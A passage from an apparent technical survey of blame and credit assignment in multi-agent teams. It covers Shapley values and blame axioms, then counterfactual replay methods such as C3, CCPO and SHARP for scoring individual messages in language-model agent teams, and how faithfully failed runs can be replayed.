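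$$\sum_i D_i - L = \sum_{|S| \ge 2} \big(|S| - 1\big)\, m(S)$$

If three checkers all miss an overcharge that any of them could have caught, the only interaction is among all three and equals −1. Their scores sum to −3 and the loss is −1, a difference of 2 × (−1). Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel, so scores that add up in one run do not prove that the reward is additive.

### The Shapley value

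The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, makes the scores add up in every case. Start with every agent at its default and switch the agents to their real actions one at a time. Each agent receives the change in reward at its own switch. In any order, these changes sum to the total loss, just as the turn-by-turn scores in COSAC sum to the gap between expected and actual reward. The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over all of them. For $n$ agents, this gives

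$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum covers every group of teammates, including the empty one. The effect is to divide each interaction equally among the agents in it. With two agents, each one's Shapley value is its difference reward minus half the interaction term.

| Failed run | Difference rewards | Interaction term | Shapley values |
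|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure | −1, −1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Overdetermined failure | 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Mismatch failure, both defaults dollars | −1, 0 | 0 | −1, 0 |
| Mismatch failure, both defaults cents | 0, −1 | 0 | 0, −1 |

The even split is an improvement for the overdetermined failure, where difference rewards assign no blame to either agent. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value for language-model agents because it divides shared responsibility this way. But the joint and overdetermined failures now have identical scores, although correcting either agent would have prevented the joint failure and only correcting both would have prevented the overdetermined one. A developer choosing what to repair can't tell from the scores whether correcting one agent would be enough.

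In the mismatch rows, the scores sum to the loss of 1 under either convention, but the default still determines which agent receives all the blame.

### Sharing out a team's shortfall

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) asked which properties a blame score should have and which methods satisfy them. They treat blame as a positive number, and the total to explain is the team's inefficiency, its average shortfall from the best possible return. They also define the inefficiency of any group of agents as the amount the team would gain if that group adopted its best policies while the others kept their current ones.

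Their list of properties includes the following:

- **Validity:** the total blame never exceeds the team's inefficiency.
- **Efficiency:** the total blame equals it.
- **Rationality:** no group receives more blame than the team would gain if that group alone improved.
- **Symmetry:** agents whose improvement would help equally, whoever else improves, receive equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent whose improvement would never help receives none.
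- **Contribution monotonicity:** blame depends only on how much an agent's improvement adds to each group's gain, and never falls when those additions grow.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent doesn't receive more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well, while its teammates stay the same.
- **Blackstone consistency:** uncertainty about how the agents behave never increases anyone's blame.

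The last is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. It applies to estimates made with incomplete knowledge, so the comparison of methods below leaves it out.

The simplest method, marginal contribution, blames each agent for the amount the team would gain if that agent alone adopted its best policy. Max-efficient rationality assigns the most total blame that the rationality condition allows. The Shapley value uses the formula above, with each group's inefficiency as $v(S)$. The Banzhaf index is similar but gives every group of teammates the same weight. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced, divides each group's inefficiency equally among the members whose improvement can make a difference, then averages over all groups.

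| Property | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |
| Rationality | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
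| Performance monotonicity | Yes | No | No | No | Weaker form |

The invoice team with the unreliable bank has an inefficiency of 0.252. A perfect amount reader alone would raise the expected return by 0.072, and a perfect account picker alone would raise it by 0.162. These marginal contributions leave 0.018 unassigned, because some of the gain appears only if both agents improve. The Shapley value splits that remainder equally, giving scores of 0.081 and 0.171. Average participation gives scores of 0.066 and 0.096, which total only 0.162.

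Marginal contribution can assign too much or too little total blame when interactions are strong. Two checkers that each miss 20 percent of overcharges let through 4 percent, and perfecting either would catch the rest. Each therefore receives a blame of 0.04, which adds up to twice the team's loss. If an amount reader and an account picker both erred in every run, improving either alone would achieve nothing, so both would receive zero blame even though the team never succeeded. The Shapley value would split the full loss equally between them, but it would break the rationality condition by blaming each agent for a loss it could not have reduced alone.

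### Why improvement can increase blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. Their proof uses a small game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other pair of choices earns 0.9.

Suppose both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the reward to 2 by choosing 2, so each receives half the blame for the loss of 2, which is 1. Now the first agent switches to 1, which raises the team's reward from 0 to 0.9. The second agent can no longer raise the reward, because every pair that includes a 1 earns 0.9. The first agent could still raise it to 2, so it receives all the blame for the remaining loss of 1.1, which is more than the 1 it received before it improved the team's reward.

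The result makes some sense, because the first agent's new choice also took away its teammate's chance to rescue the run. But a developer who uses blame to judge repairs might rewrite the first agent's instructions, see its Shapley blame rise, and discard a change that had helped the team.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation on an eight-by-eight grid with hazards. One agent steered, and a supervisor could override its moves for a small penalty. They trained the supervisor with different beliefs about how often its partner would choose well. A correct belief leads to the best policy for the team, so it should also bring the least blame. This held for marginal contribution and average participation, but with the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the supervisor could have reduced its blame by acting on a false belief.

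A second simulation tested what happens when agents must change their choices together for the team to succeed. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, repeatedly choose 0 or 1, and the team succeeds if the weights of those choosing 1 add up to at least a threshold. All four always choose 0, so the team fails every time. Thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10 require at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, to switch to 1. The table gives the total blame each method assigns, as a multiple of the team's loss, calculated from these weights and thresholds.

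| Agents that must change | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

When any one of four agents could have prevented the whole loss alone, marginal contribution assigns the full loss to each, for a total of four times the loss, but it assigns nothing when two agents would have had to change. Language-model teams can have both structures at once, with several checkers that back each other up and a chain of steps that must all succeed.

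Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested blame calculations that use estimates of the agents' policies. Applying the Shapley value directly to the estimates typically over-blamed an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with what they knew never over-blamed anyone, but it left more of the loss unexplained as uncertainty grew. Under the same rule, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small. The researchers conclude that no method is best for every purpose, and they warn that assigning too little blame weakens the incentive to improve.

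### Describing the outcome

Later work has applied the Shapley value to the probability of a particular bad outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash only if neither stops. Neither car brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

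If both cars had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.12, and Mu and Najib blame no one for that part. They divide the remaining 0.88 between the two cars. If only the first car had braked, the chance would have fallen from 1 to 0.2, a drop of 0.8. If only the second had braked, it would have fallen by 0.4. These drops sum to 1.2, which is 0.32 more than 0.88. This excess is the interaction term, and subtracting half of it from each drop gives the Shapley values, 0.64 and 0.24. The first car receives more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping, so its decision to brake would have helped more.

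Mu and Najib also state that an agent's responsibility can't fall when the outcome becomes broader, as long as the broader outcome was avoidable. The overdetermined failure is a counterexample. The amount reader's responsibility is 1 for the outcome "the sum was wrong" but 0.5 for the broader outcome "the sum or the account was wrong", because the account picker shares responsibility for the broader one. The proof assumes that an agent's Shapley value rises whenever the values of all groups rise, but the increase can come from a teammate's contribution. A developer can therefore halve an agent's blame by describing the same failed run more broadly.

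### Responsibility for a single run

For a single run, Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the "but-for" test in law, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the test's general form, a cause is a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the failure. Each checker's miss is therefore a cause by itself in the joint failure, while the two errors in the overdetermined failure are a cause only as a pair.

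A measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turns these causes into degrees of responsibility. When every agent acts once and at the same time, an agent's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause it belongs to. Each checker receives 1 in the joint failure, and the amount reader and the account picker receive 0.5 each in the overdetermined failure. These scores don't add up to the loss, but unlike the Shapley value, they show how many agents a developer would have to correct. They also need no default, because the test covers every alternative action. In the mismatch failure, changing either convention would have saved the payment, so the writer and the payment agent both receive 1.

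Triantafyllou and colleagues object that this measure ignores how many causes an agent takes part in, which is evidence of its power over the outcome. They propose a family of measures that average over causes. With equal weights, every agent in all three failed payments receives 0.5, so the distinction disappears again. Their measures do correct another flaw in Chockler and Halpern's measure, under which an agent could lower its responsibility by being ready to repeat its mistake. For example, an assassin who poisons a glass of water has a degree of responsibility of 1, but only 0.5 if he would have poisoned it later had he missed his first opportunity.

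Agents that react to each other make causes harder to identify. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or wine, and an assassin who is watching poisons the other drink. Halpern and Pearl's widely used definition of causation permits holding the assassin's action fixed. Moving the antidote would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have switched drinks too. COMA makes a similar error when it holds a later agent's action fixed after changing the message that agent read.

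Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the counterfactual run. They compared the definitions in a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In games where the two agents took 12 actions in total, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two actions as parts of causes in most runs. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50 and 112 percent, depending on the measure.

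One five-round draw had 19 possible explanations, each combining a cause with a set of changes that would have won the game. As the measures used more of this information, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. The researchers found the causes by exhaustive search, which quickly becomes impractical in longer runs. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaced it with a tree search that concentrates on promising changes.

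### Causing a failure and being at fault

All of these scores measure causal contribution, which is how the outcome depends on what an agent did. Culpability also requires a standard for what the agent should have done given what it knew. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalize moral responsibility.

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) give a traffic example in which blame based on outcomes differs from blame based on rules. One driver runs a stop sign and, by that point, can do nothing to avoid a collision. The other is driving below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver, although the first broke the law. The researchers keep their outcome-based approach because it gives practical guidance, but they regard rules as a complement to it.

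Causal contribution and fault also differ in the failed payments. In the mismatch failure, either the writer or the payment agent could have saved the run by choosing differently, but neither broke a rule. In the overdetermined failure, the amount reader did its job badly, although reading the sum correctly would not have saved the payment. An agent can also be at fault in a successful run, for example if it misreads a sum and a checker corrects it. A developer who looked only at causal contribution in failed runs would miss that error.

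A blame score should also account for what an agent could have foreseen. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the assistant's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. Overriding it with drugs that raise blood pressure would have had about an 82 percent chance of saving the patient.

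The researchers estimated that about 54 percent of this effect would have come through changes in the patient's condition and 46 percent through the later decisions of the clinician and the assistant. To divide the second part between the clinician and the assistant, they used a measure from *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which isolates the effect that passes through a chosen set of agents. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the two separate effects differed from the joint effect by as much as 95 percent. The researchers again used the Shapley value to assign shares that add up to the joint effect.

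Suppose the clinician had never worked with this version of the assistant and could not have predicted its later recommendations. The researchers suggest that the clinician would then deserve 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision, which excludes the part of the effect that would have passed through the assistant. The causal calculation produces the percentages, but it does not establish that a clinician should anticipate a patient's response and need not anticipate an unfamiliar assistant's, which is a separate judgment.

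A blame score for a language-model agent would have to take the norm from the agent's instructions and judge what the agent knew by the input it received. If checker B received a contract with the price missing, its failure to catch the overcharge makes the same causal contribution as before, but B is at fault only if its instructions told it to report missing prices.

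## Re-running language-model teams with one message changed

A trace of a language-model team is mostly text, so a program can feed the first part back to the agents and have them continue from there. A developer can therefore change one message in a recorded run and see what happens. This wasn't possible in StarCraft, and it is useful because what the earlier methods need is seldom available from a deployed team.

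| Requirement | Methods that depend on it | What a deployed language-model team usually offers |
|---|---|---|
| A numeric team reward | All of them | An automatic test for some tasks, a complaint or nothing for others |
| A short list of alternative actions | COMA, value decomposition | Free text, which a program can sample but not list |
| A trained critic | COMA | None, unless the developer trains one |
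| Many runs of similar tasks | COMA, value decomposition | Runs of varied tasks, and often a single failure to explain |
| A simulator that can return to an earlier state | Difference rewards, if the reward has no known formula | A trace, plus tools whose effects may be hard to undo |

Deployed teams can also be much larger than the ones researchers train. Zhang found that academic methods mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reported up to 4,000 steps for Kimi K2.6.

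### Restoring the trace and trying alternatives

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues train teams by re-running them. Their method, C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), uses the trace in place of a simulator and needs neither a critic nor a list of actions. It scores messages in four steps:

1. Restore the trace to the point just before an agent wrote its message.
2. Have the same agent write $n$ alternative messages from the same input.
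3. Insert each alternative and let the later agents finish the run, $c$ times per alternative.
4. Average the rewards for each alternative, then subtract the average for the other alternatives.

Writing $\hat{Q}_j$ for the average reward after alternative $j$, its score is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

C3 holds fixed only the part of the trace before the changed message. The later agents read the new message and may respond differently, so C3 avoids COMA's error of holding a later agent's action fixed.

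The writer in the earlier example sends "48000" instead of "$480.00" in 30 percent of its messages. Suppose it writes four alternative messages, three with "$480.00" and one with "48000", and the team finishes the run five times from each. The team succeeds all five times after each "$480.00" message, but only once in five after the "48000" message. Each message's score is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three, so the "48000" message scores 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and each "$480.00" message scores 1 − (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.27.

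Another draw of alternatives would give different numbers. Averaged over many draws, the other alternatives earn 0.76 and "48000" scores −0.56, the same score that the turn-by-turn formula gave. C3 and COSAC estimate the same quantity, but COSAC fits a regression to past runs while C3 carries out the alternatives.

### What the trace has to record

C3's scores are right on average if the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Let $\tau$ be the trace before the message, $S$ the team's complete state at that moment, $Y$ the later messages and $R$ the team reward. For every message $a$ that the program might insert, the condition is

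$$P\big(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a), \tau\big) = P\big(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a), S\big)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the program inserts the message instead of waiting for the agent to choose it.

Under this condition, each continuation is a fair sample of what would have followed the message, so $\hat{Q}_j$ is correct on average. The other alternatives are independent draws from the same agent, so their average reward, the baseline, equals on average the expected reward before the agent writes anything. Subtracting the baseline from $\hat{Q}_j$ therefore gives, on average, the message's advantage. The program must also fix the number of continuations in advance, because running extra ones for promising alternatives would give them too much weight in the baseline.

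The condition holds by design in Chen and colleagues' teams, whose agents read only the task, earlier messages and fixed templates. A team with tools would have to log each tool call's input, output, version and side effects, store its memory in the trace, and record each choice of next agent. If a component is truly random, the program can draw its output again, which adds noise but no bias. C3 has no guarantee if anything else affects the run, such as a database that is not reset when the text is restored.

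Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that missing state can hide even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose a writer uses dollars for half of its invoices and cents for the rest, following a setting that the trace omits, and every payment succeeds. Perhaps the dollar invoices would have failed in cents, while the cents invoices would have worked either way. Dollars would then be better by 0.5 on average. If the reverse were true, cents would be better by 0.5. The traces and rewards are identical in both cases, so analyzing them cannot reveal which convention is better. Re-running the team would reveal it, but only if the program also restored the hidden setting.

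### How many runs a score needs

Even an unbiased score varies from one set of continuations to the next. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward across continuations of the same message. For a given set of alternatives, the variance of a C3 score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

The formula does not include the number of agents. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on six teams that wrote 2 to 10 messages per run, and the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted value.

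For a message that leads to success half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. With four continuations for each of four alternatives, the score has a standard deviation of 0.29, which is large when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 34 continuations per alternative, or 136 for a single decision. Training can tolerate the noisier scores, but a developer investigating one failure would need the extra continuations.

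The program can also reduce noise by giving the compared runs the same random events. If a bank rejects one transfer in ten at random, two equally good messages will get different results 18 percent of the time when the bank decides independently in each run. If the bank's decision is the same in both runs, the messages will always get the same result. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this method to training language-model agents. Zhang notes that sharing random events can change a comparison's variance without changing what it measures.

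### Reliability in longer teams

A score is useful for choosing between messages only if the differences between the messages' scores are large compared with the noise. Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in every role. For the first message of each run, they sampled four alternatives and continued the run four times from each. They split the continuations into two halves, ranked the alternatives separately with each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings always agree, and 0 means they are unrelated.

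In the table, signal is the variance of the alternatives' true expected rewards, and noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

| Team | Messages per run | Split-half reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 2 agents taking two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
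| 5-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The expected correlation is $S/(S+2N)$, where $S$ is the signal and $N$ the noise. The factor of two appears because each half averages only two continuations, which doubles the noise variance. This prediction was within 0.04 of the measured reliability for all six teams.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in reliability to the weaker signal. Between the 2-agent and 10-agent chains, the signal fell by a factor of about 25, while the noise roughly doubled. The first agent in the 10-agent chain only restates the problem, so it makes little difference which restatement the team uses. Chen and colleagues did not measure the later agents, and C3 might rank the messages from that team's solvers much more reliably. The number of messages alone does not explain the results, since two agents taking two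 turns each had higher reliability than the 3-agent chain.

More continuations would help, but the number needed rises quickly with the length of the chain. The 2-agent chain needed two continuations per alternative in each half. By the same formula, matching its reliability would take about 25 in the 5-agent chain and roughly 100 in the 10-agent chain.

The reliability figures also leave out problems where either half gave every alternative the same score. This happened mostly when the team nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Between 163 and 346 of the 500 problems remained, depending on the team.

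### C3 against a learned critic

A critic needs no continuations once it is trained, so using one would save compute if its predictions were accurate. Chen and colleagues trained one on 400 decision points from the 2-agent chain, each with four alternatives and four continuations. They then used both methods to rank the alternatives at new decision points and compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per alternative.

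C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69 using only four continuations per alternative, compared with 0.29 for the critic. Two references of 16 continuations each had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest agreement this test could show. Training the critic on two or four times as much data did not close the gap.

The critic was a small text encoder that read at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and a larger model might have done better. The reference also came from the same method as C3's own scores, with more continuations. The test therefore measures how much sampling error affects C3's rankings, but it can't reveal a fault in the replay that affects both the reference and C3's scores.

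### Training results and cost

Chen and colleagues trained the 2-agent chain, in which a Reasoner plans a solution and an Actor carries it out. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. They trained with each method five times, using eight runs per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks, with messages limited to 512 tokens.

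| Benchmark | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| CMATH | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

C3's lead over MAGRPO was statistically significant only on MATH500. Part of C3's large lead there probably came from learning to fit answers into the first experiment's 512-token limit. In a second experiment with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5 on MATH500, more than the C3-trained team had scored with the shorter limit. Training with C3 raised this to 89.5, and MAPPO reached 88.9. The second experiment trained only one model per method.

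C3 used 37 percent fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the second experiment, because alternative messages share the earlier part of a run. C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each plan, so the agents write 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs of the same team.

The saving doesn't extend to scoring every message in a long run. With four alternatives and four continuations at each decision point, a chain of ten agents would write 760 messages, as many as in 76 complete runs. The number of messages grows with the square of the run's length, so a sequential run of 4,000 steps would require about 128 million. A developer would have to choose which messages to test. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) builds a graph of the events in a trace and uses it to decide which ones to re-run within a fixed budget.

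### Removing an agent's message

Ablation is a simpler comparison that removes an agent's message instead of replacing it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses ablation in a method called CCPO. Its team has a Thinker, which reasons about a mathematics problem, and a Solver, which reads this reasoning and gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

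where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the reward when both agents work together and $R_{\text{solo}}$ is the reward when the Solver sees only the problem. This is a difference reward whose default action is to write nothing.

The same formula does not work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. CCPO trains the Solver on a weighted average of the joint and solo rewards, after putting both on a common scale. The two have equal weight if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and the joint reward gets more weight the more the Thinker has helped. This measures how well the Solver performs with and without help, not what it contributed to a particular run. The payment agent in the invoice team poses the same problem, since no payment goes out without it.

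CCPO also adds some noise by pairing runs arbitrarily. For each problem, the program pairs four joint runs with four solo runs, takes the difference within each pair and compares the four differences. Suppose all four joint runs succeed and two of the solo runs fail. The Thinker's messages in the pairs with a failed solo run get positive scores, and its other two messages get negative ones, even though all four messages led to correct answers. This matters little for training, but it would make the scores for individual messages misleading.

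The training results were mixed. With the training algorithm GRPO, CCPO did better than a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four base models and five benchmarks. It gained 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500 with every model. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. With a second algorithm, GSPO, and two base models, CCPO did better in four comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three. All these results came from single training runs, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers.

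### The offset that ablation adds

Chen and colleagues prove that ablation measures a different quantity from C3. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected reward after message $a$, $Q(\varnothing)$ the expected reward with no message, and $V$ the expected reward before the agent writes. The ablation score is then

$$Q(a) - Q(\varnothing) = \underbrace{Q(a) - V}_{\text{advantage of the message}} + \underbrace{V - Q(\varnothing)}_{\text{offset}}$$

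The offset shifts the scores of all the agent's possible messages at that point by the same amount, and it does not shrink with more runs. Like a change of default action, it leaves the average training update unchanged but can reverse a blame score.

In the invoice team, no payment goes out if the writer sends nothing, so $Q(\varnothing)$ is 0 and the offset is 0.76. The "48000" message has an advantage of −0.56, but its ablation score is +0.2. Because a confusing figure is still better than no figure, ablation gives positive credit to the message that caused most of the failures.

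The offset's size depends on how much an empty message changes what later agents read, and on how much that affects the reward. Chen and colleagues express this as a limit:

$$|V - Q(\varnothing)| \le (\text{range of expected rewards}) \times \mathrm{TV}$$

The range runs from the worst to the best expected reward over the inputs a later agent could receive. TV is the total variation distance, the most that removing the agent can change the probability of any event. If the agent never sends an empty message and later agents read its messages word for word, TV is 1. Ablation then puts the later agents in a situation that never arises in normal operation, and the limit rules out very little.

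To measure the offset, the researchers removed the first agent's message from a 3-agent team on 150 mathematics problems. In 52 of them, the first agent had a relatively strong influence on the answer and its alternatives differed in value. In this group, the offset averaged +0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20. Some of that is sampling error, because each estimate came from few runs. An empty message and a fixed placeholder gave similar results.

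The offset helps a developer decide whether to keep an agent, since it shows what the team gains on average from having that agent. But it distorts comparisons between different agents' scores, because each agent has its own offset.

### SHARP and the Shapley value

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. The paper gives the formula for the Shapley value but describes it as requiring too much computation. SHARP instead removes each worker once, by masking its report, and takes the change in the team reward as that worker's credit.

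This approximation is a difference reward, so two workers that find the same necessary fact both get zero credit, whereas the Shapley value would give each half the credit.

The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. This part of the reward therefore doesn't penalize a planner for assigning a harmful subtask. Training also uses the team reward, with the same weight as the individual credits, and a small reward for valid tool calls.

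SHARP averaged 32.6 percent on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 percent for MATPO, a similar method that uses only the team reward. On MuSiQue, one of the four, accuracy rose from 47.0 to 50.8 percent when both the planner and the workers received individual credit. Giving individual credit to only one role raised accuracy by at most one point. The extra runs roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

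After training, 13.0 percent of the worker calls had positive credit and 4.4 percent had negative credit. The remaining 83 percent or so had zero credit because removing the worker did not change whether the answer was right. Some of those calls were probably unnecessary, and *Learning What to Skip* (2026) tries to eliminate this kind of waste by changing one component of a workflow at a time. But a worker also gets zero if a teammate duplicated its work or if the team would have failed anyway, so a developer who saw only the zero could not tell which case applied.

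### Applying C3 to a failed run

Of these methods, C3 comes closest to what a developer needs. After a wrong payment, the developer could restore the trace just before the writer's message and let the team finish the run several times with the original message and with new ones. In the example, the team would succeed 20 percent of the time with the original "48000" and 76 percent with a new message from the same writer. The developer would learn that the run could still have succeeded at that point and that the original message made success much less likely.

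The training experiments provide little evidence about how well this would work. C3 and CCPO were tested only on mathematics, SHARP mainly on question answering, and COSAC on science questions and short programs. A program can check the answers to all of these tasks. The researchers judged the credits by how well the trained teams performed or, for C3, by how closely its rankings matched those from more continuations. They did not plant errors in the runs to test whether the credits could be used to find them.

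Someone must also score every continuation. A mathematics benchmark has an answer key, but a developer may have to ask a person or another language model whether each new payment would have been correct. Chen and colleagues note that a judge's inconsistency adds to $\sigma^2$, so the developer must run more continuations. Running more will not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

C3 also misses consistent errors, as COMA does, because it samples the alternatives from the same agent. A writer that always sends "48000" would get no blame on average, however many continuations the developer ran.

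The developer could instead get the alternative messages from a different model, rewrite the writer's instructions or write a better message by hand. Zhang points out, though, that each choice of reference action defines a different quantity. Inserting "$480.00" would show that a clearer message could have prevented the payment error, but the developer would first have to suspect that the format was the problem.

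## Whether a failed run can be replayed faithfully

Trying a new message in a failed run shows that message's effect only if everything else starts from the same state. A developer has to restore the language model's internal state, the text and tool results the agents had read, the outside systems they had changed, and the random events still to come. C3 assumes that the trace captures all of this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, reviewed several methods that re-run agents from a recorded point. None came with a report of how often an unedited replay agreed with the original run.

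How faithful a replay must be depends on the question. An exact replay produces the same continuation, token for token. A weaker replay preserves only the probability of each continuation. The weaker replay is enough for C3, which averages over new continuations, but not for determining what would have happened to one particular payment with the same random outcomes.

### The model's internal state

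A language model writes one token at a time and stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Replay methods usually discard these results and feed the recorded text back in, on the assumption that this returns the model to the same state.

A replayed run returns to almost the same state as the original. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on how many other requests the server is processing and on whether the model reads the text in one pass or generates it token by token. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

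Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems, at points where the two most likely next tokens had similar probabilities. The credit score was the share of correct answers after the chosen token minus the share after the runner-up, usually with four continuations of each. Matteson calculated every score three times, twice from the saved internal state and once after re-entering the text, using the same random seeds each time. The scores would therefore have matched if not for rounding differences. The table shows the main experiment.

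| Compared with the first exact replay | Second exact replay | Re-entered text |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that changed sign, or changed to or from zero | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Scores that switched between positive and negative | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between the tokens selected as decisive | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Across six setups and three models, re-entering the text changed scores 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the exact replay did. Repeating the exact replay changed 9 to 23 percent of scores. These figures exclude tokens that scored zero in every pass. Counting only tokens with a nonzero score in the first exact replay narrows the gap to between 7 and 21 points.

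The disagreement disappeared when Matteson switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on how the server groups its requests. All three passes then gave identical results at all 395 tokens tested.

This noise mostly cancels out in averages because the errors go in both directions. In the main experiment, re-entering the text shifted the average score by −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Picking out individual tokens is less reliable. The last row of the table shows the overlap between two passes for tokens with an absolute score of at least 0.5, calculated as the number selected in both passes divided by the number selected in at least one. On one model, this overlap was 0.34 after re-entry, compared with 0.63 for two exact replays.

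The same problem affects the search for a single harmful message from a team. Suppose one message in a run of ten lowered the chance of success by 0.3 and the other nine made no difference. Suppose also that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.29, the figure for C3 with four alternatives and four continuations. The average of the ten scores then has a standard error of about 0.09, but the harmful message gets the lowest score only about 35 percent of the time.

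Rounding probably adds little to C3's noise, since C3 draws new continuations whose results already vary. It matters more to a developer who wants to repeat a run exactly. Matteson deliberately chose tokens that were close calls, so the rates for ordinary tokens should be lower.

### Repaired, or only luckier?

In a team, the agents also have to read the same messages and tool results as before. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system designed to reproduce them. It restarts the team's program and intercepts each call to a model or tool. If the request matches the recorded one, SymTrace returns the recorded answer. Otherwise, the replay stops. At a chosen step, SymTrace reconnects the team to the live models and tools.

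Three agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, each attempted the same 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. For each failure, three annotators independently marked the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three agreed on the step in 74 percent of cases.

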